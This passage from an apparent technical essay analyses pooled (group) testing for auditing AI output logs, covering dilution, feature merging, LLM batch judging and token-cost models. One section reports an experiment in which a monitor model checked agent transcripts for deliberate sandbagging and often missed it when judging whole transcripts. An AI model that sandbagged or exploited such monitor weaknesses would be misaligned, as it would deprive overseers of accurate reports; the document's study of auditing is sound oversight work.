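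Dilution also makes it riskier to choose a pool size only to minimise the number of tests. In *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?*, a designer who does this at a prevalence of 10%, believing that d is 0.3, chooses pools of 25, the largest allowed, and expects to find only 41% of cases. Requiring an expected sensitivity of at least 95% prevents this, but only if the designer has the right dilution curve. At a prevalence of 1%, a designer who believes that d is 0.01 chooses pools of 11 and expects a sensitivity of 97.6%. If d is really 0.075, the sensitivity is 83.6%, and no pool size would have met the 95% requirement.

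Laboratory results vary widely. Yang and Hong cite one study of Covid-19 tests in which estimated sensitivity fell from 93% in pools of five to 91% in pools of 10 and 81% in pools of 50. In another, on hepatitis E, individual tests found 17 infected donations among 10,141, and pools of 96 found only eight. Many statisticians assume that pools are small enough to avoid this problem. Maung and Zheng (2026), in *Evaluating Treatment Effects Using Group Testing with Retesting of Positive Groups*, give pools and single samples the same error rates, and call this reasonable for low to moderate pool sizes. Aldridge and Ellis think this assumption is fairly realistic for pools of up to 10 and less so for pools of 100 or more. Alizad-Rahvar and colleagues advise at most six samples per pool when screening people without symptoms, who may carry little virus. Capping pool size is the simplest protection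 against dilution, but it gives up most of the savings from very large first pools.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2017) show in *Optimal group testing designs for estimating prevalence with uncertain testing errors* that error rates can be estimated from the screen itself if sensitivity doesn't depend on pool size. This requires three pool sizes. The smallest pools mainly provide information about specificity, the largest about sensitivity, and those in between about prevalence.

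Yang and Hong show why dilution makes this much harder. Their Bayesian model lets a pool's sensitivity follow any curve that never falls as the share of positives in the pool rises, and estimates that curve from the data. They prove that a higher prevalence with a lower curve can fit each pool's results equally well. The range of possible answers can be narrowed only by the limits on the curve and by comparisons between pools that differ in size or in their members' risk. In a simulated hepatitis E survey based on 6,790 real people, an analysis that ignored dilution underestimated the baseline odds of infection by a factor of up to 1.96. The Bayesian model removed most of that error.

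The model was less good at detecting whether dilution was present at all. In simulations with mild dilution, its default settings gave strong evidence of no dilution more than half the time for most of the curves tried, so such a result doesn't justify using large pools. The data are least informative about pools with a very small share of positives, and a large first-stage pool in a log audit typically contains at most one harmful output.

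Yang and Hong recommend calibration pools with a known number of positives. In medicine, this takes many people and tests if researchers have to form the pools at random. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert simulated a validation study at 5% prevalence in which sensitivity fell by two percentage points with each sample added to a pool. The study needed about 31,700 people and 92,800 tests, and pooling was worthwhile only if the whole programme covered more than 147,000 people. An auditor of text can make calibration pools far more easily by copying known harmful outputs into pools of harmless ones. Testing a thousand such pools of the same size would measure a sensitivity near 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points, if the planted outputs are as hard to spot as the ones in the log.

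## Pooled tests that can read model outputs

A laboratory can mix ten blood samples and test them together because antigen from any one of them spreads through the whole tube. Ten model replies can't be mixed this way, because averaging them word by word would produce nonsense and joining them end to end would still leave ten replies to read. An auditor therefore has to decide what a pooled test on text should be, and there are at least three options.

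The simplest pooled test is to put all the outputs of a pool in one prompt and ask a language model whether any is harmful. This works with any model that accepts long prompts, but the model still has to read every word.

The auditor could also have one model summarise the pool and another judge the summary. Judging a short summary is quick, but the first model still has to read all the outputs to write it. A summary of 100 outputs tends to describe what they have in common, so it could easily leave out the one harmful detail. Summarising each output in a line or two would probably be safer, and the auditor could reuse those lines in every pool and at every stage. But if a harmful output's summary looked harmless, the auditor would then miss that output every time.

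The third candidate most closely resembles mixing blood samples. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called features, that represents the input. The auditor can run the first layers on each output separately, merge the pool's features into one set, and run the remaining layers once on that set to get a verdict for the whole pool.

All three differ from batching, which puts several outputs in one prompt and asks for a separate verdict on each. The two prompts can be identical except for the question at the end. A batch doesn't need to be split afterward because every output already has a verdict, but after a positive pooled test the auditor knows only that something in the pool is harmful. Most experiments in which language models judge many items at once use batches, so they are only indirect evidence about pooling.

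### Neural group testing

Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, ran the first full trial of pooled testing for content moderation. The task was to find firearms in a set of 48,800 images, of which 0.1%, or about 50, showed one. An image-recognition network tested the images singly or in pools of up to 16. Liang and Zou compared three ways of merging a pool:

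- Pixel merging averages the images into a single blurred picture, which the network then judges.
- Feature merging runs the first fifth of the network's layers on each image, takes the largest value of each feature across the pool, and runs the other layers once.
- Tree merging combines pairs of images early in the network, then pairs of pairs after further layers, until one set of features remains.

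They trained the network further on pools, half of which contained a firearm. The table shows some of the results, with computation given relative to testing each image individually.

| Merging | Pool size | Stages | Firearms found | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | One | 100% | 100% |
| Pixels | 2 | Two | 92% | 56% |
| Pixels | 4 | Two | 64% | 39% |
| Features | 8 | Two | 100% | 36% |
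| Features | 16 | Two | 100% | 40% |
| Features | 16 | More than two | 100% | 31% |
| Tree | 16 | Two | 100% | 46% |
| Tree | 16 | More than two | 100% | 26% |

Pixel merging badly dilutes the signal. In an average of four pictures, a gun that appears in one keeps only a quarter of its contrast. Taking the largest value of each feature avoids this, because a feature that responds strongly to a gun keeps its value however many other images are in the pool.

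Merging features had a different drawback, in that false alarms became more common as pools grew. In the two-stage design, each image in a positive pool is then tested on its own, so we can work out from the total number of tests how many pools tested positive. With feature merging, about 0.3% of clean pools of two raised a false alarm, compared with about 4% of clean pools of eight and 11% of clean pools of 16. With tree merging, about 25% of clean pools of 16 did. The single-image test wrongly flagged 0.18% of images, so testing 16 clean images separately would produce at least one false alarm only about 3% of the time, and merging itself evidently made clean pools look suspicious. The training may have contributed, since half of the training pools contained a firearm.

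Extra stages helped so much because each false alarm on a pool of 16 led to 16 single tests in the two-stage design. The cheapest design also wrongly flagged only 0.02% of harmless images, compared with 0.18% for single testing, because an image had to test positive several times to be flagged.

The perfect recall is weaker evidence than it looks. The network found all of about 50 firearms, but its true sensitivity could still be about 94%. It also had labelled examples of the one kind of object it had to detect, and a gun is easier to define than most of what an auditor would call harmful in AI outputs.

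### Counting with compressed sensing

In *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023) built on this trial with a much larger test. They mixed 931 different firearm images into sets of a million images, at prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. Their network merges features in the same way but outputs how many of the eight images in a pool are objectionable, not just whether any are.

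The method takes 100 images at a time and places each one in four of 50 overlapping pools. The network counts the objectionable images in each pool, and a decoding algorithm looks for the set of objectionable images that best fits these counts. This approach borrows from compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a small number of sums. The pools are fixed in advance, so the method needs only one round of tests.

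If the network misses a firearm in one pool, the other three pools containing it can outweigh the error. Dorfman's scheme clears every item in a pool after a single miss. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly found more of the firearms with their method than with two-stage pools of eight. They also found misses were most common when a pool contained just one firearm. When harm is rare, almost every positive pool contains just one harmful output.

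The counting method used about 61% of the computation of single testing at every prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, it processed a million images in 50 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for single testing and 35 for the two-stage design. It was faster than the two-stage design only when at least 4% of images were objectionable. When harm is rare, the counting method therefore misses less of it than the two-stage design but needs more computation.

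Ghosh and colleagues also tried tree merging, the most efficient method in the 2020 trial, but dropped it because it was not accurate enough on their images. A merging method that works on one collection may therefore fail on another, even when both are searched for firearms.

### From images to text

Liang and Zou suggested text as a next step. Nobody seems to have since published a trial on text of a pooled test that gives one verdict per pool, although researchers have merged texts inside language models for a related purpose.

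*RevMUX* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) batches texts inside the network by combining their features partway through, running the remaining layers once, and then separating the result into one verdict per text. On four standard tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, merging texts in pairs reduced the average accuracy of BERT, a small older model, from 83.2% to 81.8%. With the T5 models, the loss grew with model size, from 2.8 percentage points for the smallest to 9.3 for the largest. Accuracy also fell as more texts were merged, up to the maximum of 16.

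Llama 3 8B, the largest model Xu and colleagues tried, scored 86.4% with merging and 78.2% without. But the merging components had been trained on the tasks, unlike the unmerged model, so this comparison is weak evidence about merging itself. A pooled test might be easier than what they attempted, because it needs only one verdict and doesn't have to keep the texts apart. However, their tasks had no rare class, and a method that preserves the general sense of two reviews may still lose one dangerous sentence among 16 transcripts.

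Choosing where to merge means trading accuracy against speed. With BERT, running six layers on each text before merging preserved accuracy much better than merging at the start, but it reduced the speedup from about 2.1 times to 1.5. Merging after the last layer would save almost nothing, because a simple classifier can score each output's finished features with very little computation. Feature merging is therefore useful only if it happens early, before the network has extracted much of each text's meaning.

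Merging is simpler when the auditor already has an example of the harm. Many systems represent a text as a vector and measure the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their vectors. *Group Testing for Accurate and Efficient Range-Based Near Neighbor Search* (2023) describes a search that adds up the vectors in a pool and compares the sum with the query. If the result reaches the threshold, the search splits the pool in half and continues. It can get the sum for any pool by subtracting running totals computed in advance.

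The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. If no similarity is negative, a pool that contains a match therefore reaches the threshold however large it is, so dilution never causes a miss. But large pools cause false alarms. If unrelated texts have an average similarity of 0.05, 16 of them together reach a threshold of 0.8. An auditor could use this test to find close copies of a known harmful output, such as a set of weapon instructions that has already turned up once, but it would not find harmful outputs that don't resemble the example.

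### What batches show

For most auditors, the practical choice is to put many outputs in one prompt. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They gave eight commercial models 3,962 tweets that trained coders had already labelled, in batches of 1 to 1,000. The models judged, for example, whether each tweet was relevant to content moderation and which topic it covered.

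Six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100 tweets. Costs fell by more than 80%, mainly because the instructions were sent once per batch instead of once per tweet. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, and many of their responses were unusable. Most models lost 5 to 9 points on the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet was relevant once batches reached 1,000 tweets.

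*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a marked decline at 1,000 texts. In more than half of the prompt configurations, however, some larger batch size was more accurate than one text at a time. Pipal and colleagues also found that several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately as batch size increased. They suggest that seeing other tweets helps a model place the boundaries between categories. A reviewer of AI outputs might benefit in the same way if judging whether an output is harmful depends partly on comparing it with others.

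Some models fail at much smaller batch sizes. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 26B returned unusable responses for 72% of the items in one classification task with only ten items per prompt. Qwen3-30B did so for 51% of the items in another task, and in a separate batching check GPT-5.5 did so for 68% of the items in that same task. An auditor would notice these failures and could rerun the batch. A pooled test avoids the problem of matching labels to items, but its failures are harder to see because a "no" looks the same whether the model considered all 100 outputs or only the first 20.

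### One harmful output among a hundred

A model that keeps its accuracy in batches of 100 might still be a poor pooled test. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

accuracy = π·Se + (1 − π)·Sp

Here π is the share of positive items in the test set. In the relevance task of Pipal and colleagues, 59% of the tweets were relevant, so an accuracy of 90% could come from a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%, or from a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 100%. In a log of a million outputs with 1,000 harmful ones, a reviewer with the first pair of rates would miss 50 harmful outputs and raise about 170,000 false alarms, while a reviewer with the second pair would miss 170 and raise none.

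Even if both rates were known, they might not hold in a log audit, because they come from batches in which positives were common. A batch of 100 tweets contained about 59 relevant ones. In a log audit, most pools of 100 contain no harmful outputs, and a contaminated pool usually contains only one. A model that labeled everything in that contaminated pool harmless would be 99% accurate but would miss the harmful output.

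The closest evidence comes from Ghorbanpour and Fraser's *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025). They hid hateful, offensive or toxic sentences in numbered lists of harmless ones and asked three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. The main experiments used prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 128 random trials per setting.

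When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. The models found explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse, and usually did best with sentences near the beginning of the prompt. An auditor could allow for the effect of position by shuffling a pool and testing it twice, so that an output near the end in the first test might come earlier in the second.

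Part of the loss may come from the models flagging sentences less readily in long lists. Given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 flagged 71% of a dataset in which 38% of the sentences were hateful. In long lists, the share it flagged was close to the true share. A model that flags fewer sentences will miss more harmful ones even if it is just as good at telling them from harmless ones. If this explains much of the effect, a prompt that tells the model to flag anything doubtful could recover some of the loss, but it would also produce more false alarms. The prompts in the experiment instead told the models to leave out a sentence if they were unsure.

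These results probably understate what a current model can do, but they leave out the hardest cases. The lowest share of harmful sentences in the main experiments was 5%, or one in 20. Many lists contained ten or more harmful sentences, and a pooled test would have been right if the model had noticed any one of them. The designs in the earlier sections use pools in which only one output in 32, or one in 729, is harmful.

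A small experiment on long agent transcripts comes nearer to a pooled test. It used GPT-4.1 mini to check 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, about half of them harmless, for signs that an agent had deliberately held back its abilities. The model scored each transcript as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages, with the highest chunk score used as the transcript's score. In three categories of misbehaviour, scoring in chunks caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the cases that whole-transcript scoring had missed. It raised no false alarms and did worse than whole-transcript scoring on only one transcript. Neither method caught anything in two other categories, which had 70 transcripts in total.

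Giving one verdict on a whole transcript amounts to a pooled test of its chunks, so this is a fairly direct demonstration of dilution in text. All the transcripts fitted easily within the model's limit of a million tokens, and the same model can retrieve a planted fact from anywhere in a text of that length, so judging whether behaviour is deceptive is evidently much harder than finding a planted fact. The experiment used one small model, and most of the agents had been told to misbehave, so the size of the effect may differ with other reviewers. But it suggests that an auditor may do better to divide a long transcript than to combine it with others.

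Some misbehaviour may be visible only across many messages, so dividing a transcript into chunks that are too short would hide it. Separate outputs in a pool seldom depend on one another in this way.

### Readers that can point

A chemical test on mixed serum can't show which man the antigen came from, so the laboratory has to test again. A model that reads a whole pool may be able to identify the harmful output straight away. The nested designs in the earlier sections split positive pools because a test could only give a yes-or-no result, but designers can choose whether to limit a model in this way.

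Suppose a pool of 729 contains one harmful output. After the first positive test, the nested design needs 18 more tests to find it. The auditor could instead ask the reviewer to name the most suspicious output and test that one alone. If the test is positive, the auditor tests the other 728 together in case there is another harmful output, for a total of two further tests. If it is negative, the auditor returns to splitting, and the total is 19. When the reviewer names the right output with probability a, the average is

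2a + 19(1 − a) = 19 − 17a

This is less than 18 whenever a is above 1/17 (about 6%), so asking for a name is worthwhile even if the reviewer is usually wrong.

A reviewer who always names a harmful output when the pool contains one would need about 3,400 tests for a million outputs at p = 0.001, compared with 18,000 for the nested design. This is below the entropy bound of 11,400 yes-or-no tests because naming one of 729 candidates can provide up to 9.5 bits. Finding a harmful output also takes only two positive tests instead of seven. If misses are independent and sensitivity is 0.95, the auditor therefore finds about 90% of harmful outputs instead of 70%.

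How often a model names the right item is less certain. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that their models were better at estimating how many sentences in a long list were harmful than at locating them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which collected 184 logs of failed tasks by teams of AI agents. Human experts marked the step that caused each failure, and GPT-4o then tried to find that step in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step, or by binary search, in which it tried to identify which half of the log contained the error and repeated this on the half it chose.

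| Method on the longer logs | Right agent | Right step | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 57% | 4% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 44% | 7% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 36% | 8% | 87,720 |

Guessing at random would find the right step about 4% of the time. The binary search splits the log much as a nested design splits a pool. The longer logs average 29 steps, so the search needs about five halvings. A 7% success rate therefore means that each answer was right only about 58% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The search also had no way to recover from a wrong answer. An auditor who splits a pool and tests every part would be safer, because a miss in one part doesn't rule out the others.

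*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with much newer models. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic named the right step in 43–52% of the shorter logs, which have nine steps on average, and in 25–39% of the longer ones. There were only 28 longer logs, so each log is worth 3.6 points of a score. Even so, the improvement over 2025 is large, and all the rates are far above the 6% at which asking for a name starts to save tests.

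The step that ruins a task may be harder to find than a harmful output. To find that step, a model has to follow the whole task and judge which of several mistakes was decisive, whereas a reply that explains how to make a weapon is harmful regardless of the text around it. But every log in these experiments was known to contain a failure, and none was as long as a pool of several hundred outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards zero in the longest logs, which had around 100 steps.

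Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal features of seven small open models. A simple classifier trained on a model's features often located the failing step when the model's own answer did not. For a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier was right on 48% of the shorter logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Some of the gap arose because only the classifier had learned from labelled examples. An auditor with access to a model's internal features and enough known harmful outputs could probably identify harmful outputs more accurately with such a classifier than by asking the model.

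### Readers that can count

An exact count of the harmful outputs in a pool gives the auditor more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but less than a test that identifies a harmful output. At p = 0.001, the count for a pool of 729 carries about 1.6 bits on average, compared with almost one bit for the verdict. The auditor could also keep yes-or-no answers but ask better questions, such as whether a pool contains at least two harmful outputs.

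Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds*, study questions of this kind, where the tester chooses a threshold for each pool. They first explain why theory has to restrict the questions. If the tester could ask anything, they could number every possible set of positives in binary and ask whether each digit of the true set's number is 1. This would identify the set in the fewest yes-or-no answers possible, but whoever answers would have to know the set already. Asking a language model which half of a pool contains the harmful output raises a milder form of the same problem, because a model that can answer reliably has already found the output and could be asked directly which one it is.

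No choice of yes-or-no question can beat the entropy bound. Tran and colleagues point out that thresholds add little to designs that adapt to earlier results, because ordinary tests already approach the bound when positives are rare enough. Thresholds help when the tester must choose all the pools in advance. In that case, a first set of ordinary tests finds nearly all the positives, and a second set uses higher thresholds to find the rest. Under ideal conditions, the number of tests approaches the bound.

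The second step is useful for an audit even without the theory. Once the auditor knows that one output in a pool is harmful, they learn nothing about the others by asking whether the pool contains anything harmful, so they can ask whether it contains at least two harmful outputs instead. They can also remove the known output and repeat the original question, which a laboratory can't do with serum it has already mixed.

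Tran and colleagues assume that the answers are always right. Ghosh and colleagues' network was usually within one of the true count, which is impressive for pools with four or five firearms but less helpful when the number is nearly always zero or one. An auditor who wants to find every harmful output should therefore not stop when the number confirmed matches the reviewer's count. One more test on the rest of the pool can catch a harmful output that the count missed.

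## What it costs to read a pool

The designs so far treat testing a pool as costing the same as testing one output. That is roughly true for a laboratory, which pays for each assay, but AI providers charge for every token a model reads.

### A fixed part and a part that grows

Suppose a test on m outputs costs a + b·m, where a is the fixed cost of each test and b is the cost of reading one output. The fixed cost covers the instructions, the verdict and any overhead of making the call. Testing one output on its own then costs a + b. The earlier sections in effect assumed that b is zero.

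Any pooled design that clears outputs by reading them must put every output in at least one pool. The auditor therefore pays b for each output before any follow-up begins, and the cost per output can't fall below b. Single tests cost a + b per output, so pooling can reduce the cost by a factor of at most

(a + b)/b = 1 + a/b

The prevalence p doesn't appear in this limit, so it holds however rare harm is. The derivation is our own, not a published result, but it needs nothing beyond the cost model. Three cases give a sense of the size:

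- With 2,000 tokens of instructions and outputs of 500 tokens, a/b is 4 and pooling saves at most a factor of 5.
- If the provider stores the instructions and charges a tenth of the price to reuse them, they cost as much as 200 ordinary tokens. The limit falls to 1.4.
- With agent transcripts of 50,000 tokens and instructions at full price, the limit is 1.04.

These cases leave out the verdict, which is short if the model only answers yes or no.

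### How the best design changes

In units of one single-output test, a nested design now costs

(a·T + b·R) / (a + b)

per output. T is the expected number of tests per output, which the earlier formula gives. R is the expected number of times the reviewer reads each output:

R = 1 + (1 − q^(m₁)) + (1 − q^(m₂)) + … + (1 − q^(mₖ))

This equals the average wait in rounds that Balzer derived, because an output is read once in each round it goes through. At p = 0.001 it is 1.85 for the seven-stage design and 1.03 for Dorfman's. The seven-stage design keeps T low by starting with pools of 729, but about half of those pools test positive, so the reviewer has to read about half the log a second time.

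The auditor finds the best design by setting c(m) = (a + b·m)/(a + b) in the shortest-path recursion. The table gives the results at p = 0.001 with perfect tests. A cost of 1 means the design costs the same as testing each output individually.

| Case | Lowest possible cost | Best two-stage design | Best nested design | Seven stages from 729 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for every test | none | 0.063 (pools of 32) | 0.018 (seven stages from 729) | 0.018 |
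| 500-token outputs, full-price instructions | 0.20 | 0.256 (pools of 29) | 0.237 (pools of 54, 9 and 3) | 0.38 |
| 500-token outputs, cached instructions | 0.714 | 0.748 (pools of 17) | 0.747 (pools of 18 and 2) | 1.33 |
| 50,000-token transcripts | 0.962 | 0.974 (pools of 6) | 0.974 (pools of 6) | 1.78 |

The design that needs the fewest tests is the most expensive of the three in every case where reading costs money, and in two cases it costs more than not pooling at all. The best first pools are much smaller, and stages beyond the second make little difference to the cost. With cached instructions, a middle stage saves less than 0.1%.

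Rarer harm doesn't lower the cost much either. With full-price instructions, the best two-stage design costs 0.256 at p = 0.001 and 0.206 at p = 0.00001, so harm that is a hundred times rarer lowers the cost by only a fifth. Pooling also stops saving money at a lower prevalence. The limit was about 31% when every test had the same price, but two-stage pooling now costs more than single tests above about 22% with full-price instructions, 7% with cached ones and 1% with long transcripts.

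Reading adds the most cost to designs that read each output several times. At p = 0.001, putting each output in nine overlapping pools of 700 costs about 1.8 times as much as single testing, even with full-price instructions. If the auditor repeats every negative test to catch misses, the reviewer reads every output at least twice. With cached instructions, this costs at least 1.4 times as much as testing each output once.

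An auditor who pays for a model to read a whole pool has little reason to ask only whether the pool contains a harmful output. If the model can list the harmful outputs, most of the rereading is unnecessary. Suppose the auditor puts 100 outputs in a prompt, asks for the numbers of any harmful ones and confirms each with a single test. The cost in the full-price case is then about 0.209, assuming no errors. This is a form of batching, and it costs less than any nested design in the table because it needs hardly any follow-up.

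### What providers charge

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's price list. Google's prices for this model apply until the end of 2026.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
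| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.075 |

Cached input is text at the start of a prompt that the provider has already processed for an earlier request. The usual rate is still a tenth of the input price, but some newer models have lower rates. The rate is a twentieth for Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. Cheaper caching lowers the cost of single tests but not the cost of reading pools, so pooling can save less. At a twentieth, the 2,000 tokens of instructions cost as much as 100 uncached tokens, and the limit on what pooling can save falls from 1.4 to 1.2. At a fortieth, the limit is 1.1.

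Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but an auditor who sends a steady stream of requests pays this only occasionally. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the standard cache lasts five minutes and each use renews it at no extra charge. With OpenAI's newer models, the prompt is cached by default up to the end of the latest user message. This would include the outputs under review, so the auditor would pay a quarter more to read them. The auditor can avoid this by marking the end of the instructions as the only point to save up to.

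Caching can't make the outputs themselves cheaper to read when the auditor moves them between pools. A provider reuses stored work only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text, so an output that comes third in one pool and first in another has to be read again at full price. The auditor could instead cache a whole pool and ask further questions about it, but would then pay the extra quarter on every first-stage pool, when only a few will test positive and need more questions.

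Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on every model in the table. A ten-token verdict therefore costs as much as reading 50 tokens, which is worth adding to *a* once the instructions are cached. If the model explains each verdict in 200 tokens, the explanation costs twice as much as reading a 500-token output, and the limit on savings rises by 2. An auditor can get most of that saving by asking for explanations of positive verdicts only.

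Batch processing is a separate discount for submitting many ordinary requests together and accepting a delay. It doesn't require putting several outputs in one prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half price for it. This halves both a and b, so their ratio and the limit stay the same. But the delay favours designs with few stages, because each stage adds a wait. *Batch Mode*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its evaluation software, puts the usual wait at under an hour and the longest at 24 hours. In the worst case, seven stages could therefore take a week, compared with a day for testing each output singly.

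Large pools can also incur surcharges. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A pool of more than about 195 outputs of 500 tokens each would exceed that limit. So would two 50,000-token transcripts plus the instructions, and reading them together would cost almost five times as much as reading them separately. OpenAI doubles the input price of the models in the table for long prompts. Most other recent Claude models have a flat per-token price for prompts of up to a million tokens.

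Suppose the auditor tests a million outputs of 500 tokens with Opus 5.5, using cached instructions, batch processing and ten-token verdicts. Each single test costs as much as 650 input tokens, so testing the whole log costs about $1,300. With p = 0.001, sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.99, two-stage pools of 15 reduce the cost to about $1,050. But if errors are independent, the two-stage design finds about 902 of the 1,000 harmful outputs instead of 950. The auditor saves $250 but misses 48 more harmful outputs, a saving of about $5 per additional miss. The saving was about $200 per additional miss when testing a pool or a single output cost one cent.

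Sharing instructions saves more when the outputs are short. Pipal and colleagues cut their token costs by about 84% by putting 100 tweets in each prompt. In our cost model, this implies that the fixed part of each prompt cost between five and six times as much as reading and labelling one tweet. Short instructions may not be cacheable, since the minimum is 512 tokens on Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 on OpenAI's. With 500 tokens of uncached instructions and 50-token replies, sharing can cut the cost by at most a factor of 11. OpenAI suggests lengthening such instructions to reach the minimum. Padding them to 1,024 tokens and reading them from the cache at a tenth of the price would lower that factor to about 3.

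### Saving time without saving tokens

The fixed part looks much larger in seconds than in dollars. Qu, Madden and Li (2026), in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, timed five commercial models on five tasks, such as picking out positive film reviews and extracting clauses from contracts. They gave each model 100 documents per task, in prompts of one to 100 documents (at most ten for the contracts), and asked for a separate answer on each document. They then modelled the time for a call as a fixed overhead plus an amount for each token read and each token written.

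The fitted overhead was roughly 0.3 to 1.7 seconds per call, which covers waiting in the provider's queue, sending data over the network and loading the model's weights from memory. Reading took at most 0.0003 seconds per token, often too little to measure, while writing took about 0.004 to 0.017 seconds per token. Overhead therefore made up most of the time for short documents, and putting many of them in each prompt cut the total time by a factor of up to 14. The gain was much smaller on contracts of about 9,800 tokens, because the models had to write around 960 tokens for each contract.

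The same limit, 1 + a/b, fits these results if a and b are times. For film reviews on Gemini 3 Flash, a is about 1.05 seconds. The time to read a review and write its answer, b, is about 0.076 seconds, nearly all of it spent writing the answer. The limit is therefore about 15, and the measured saving was 14.

The bill for the same task would fall much less. A prompt with one review has about 135 tokens of instructions, 50 of review and 17 of answer. Putting 100 reviews in a prompt shares the instructions among them, but the model still has to read every review and write every answer. At the prices Pipal and colleagues list for this model, an output token costs six times as much as an input token, so sharing the instructions can cut the bill by a factor of at most about 1.9. Caching would have reduced the price of any instructions long enough to qualify, but Qu and colleagues had switched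 it off.

A pooled test with one verdict could save even more time, because the model would write one answer instead of 100. The old premise that a pool takes no longer to test than a single output is then nearly true. But Qu and colleagues warn that their straight-line model becomes inaccurate for very long prompts, where each token has to be compared with many others. An auditor can also save time by sending many single requests at once, if the provider's rate limits allow it. If they don't, small batches achieve most of the possible time saving. Qu and colleagues recommend eight documents per prompt, which captured a median of 89% of it.

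Qu and colleagues found no loss of accuracy overall, but the result was less clear on the one task that resembles a search for rare harm. In that task, only one of the 100 scientific abstracts was relevant, and two models' scores fluctuated as the batch size changed. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the score being unstable because it depends on a single document. That seems right, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model misses one harmful output among 100.

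### When a pool is cheap to judge

Pooling can still save a lot if b is small compared with a. There are a few ways to achieve this, and each creates its own risk of missing harmful outputs.

Merging features inside a neural network saves money only on the layers after the merge, because each output must still go through the earlier layers separately. Liang and Zou ran the first fifth of the layers on each image separately, so merging could cut the cost by at most a factor of 5, the same limit as in the case with full-price instructions. Merging earlier raises the limit, but Xu and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy on texts. The auditor also needs a model whose layers they can run separately, which rules out the commercial services priced above.

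Summaries reduce b if they already exist. Suppose a company has kept a 25-token summary of every 500-token output for some other purpose. A pooled test on the summaries could then be up to 28 times cheaper than single tests that read the full text with cached instructions. If the auditor has to pay for the summaries, the saving disappears. Leaving out the instructions, reading an output and writing its summary costs as much as reading 625 tokens, while a single test with a ten-token verdict costs as much as reading 550. The auditor would also miss any harmful output whose summary looks harmless, but could estimate how often this happens by summarising known harmful outputs and checking how many the reviewer catches.

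Embeddings, the vectors used in similarity searches, are cheaper to make. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists its cheapest embedding model at $0.02 per million tokens, so embedding a million outputs of 500 tokens each would cost $10. Testing a pool by the sum of its vectors then costs almost nothing, but it detects little except close copies of a known harmful output. Comparing each vector separately is also so cheap that pooling may not be worth the extra false alarms.

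Reasoning could make the fixed part of the cost very large. Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for that reasoning as output. If a model spends 3,000 tokens reasoning about a prompt, however many outputs the prompt contains, the reasoning costs as much as reading 15,000 tokens. With 500-token outputs and cached instructions, pooling could then cut the cost by a factor of up to 31.

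In practice, reasoning grows with the number of items, but less than proportionally. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used 2,973 reasoning tokens on a question by itself and 689 per question when 15 shared a prompt, or about 10,300 for the whole prompt. A straight line through these two points gives about 2,450 tokens per prompt plus about 530 per question. With these figures, the limit of 31 falls to about 5. A yes-or-no verdict on a pool might need less reasoning than 15 separate answers, so the limit could be between 5 and 31.

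The shorter reasoning had little effect on accuracy in that experiment, because much of what the model dropped was needless rechecking. It may reduce accuracy more when screening for harmful outputs. A model might need all 3,000 tokens to check whether one piece of code hides a back door, and in a pool it has to choose which outputs to examine closely before it has analyzed any of them carefully.

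Pooling with human reviewers comes closest to laboratory testing, where testing a pool costs about as much as testing one sample. A model could condense each pool of 32 outputs into a 150-word digest that takes a reviewer a minute to read, about as long as one output. If a minute of a reviewer's time costs 50 cents, having Opus 5.5 read a 500-token output adds only 0.2 cents. At p = 0.001 and with no errors, reviewers would need about 1,050 hours for a million outputs instead of 16,700, the same saving as in Dorfman's scheme.

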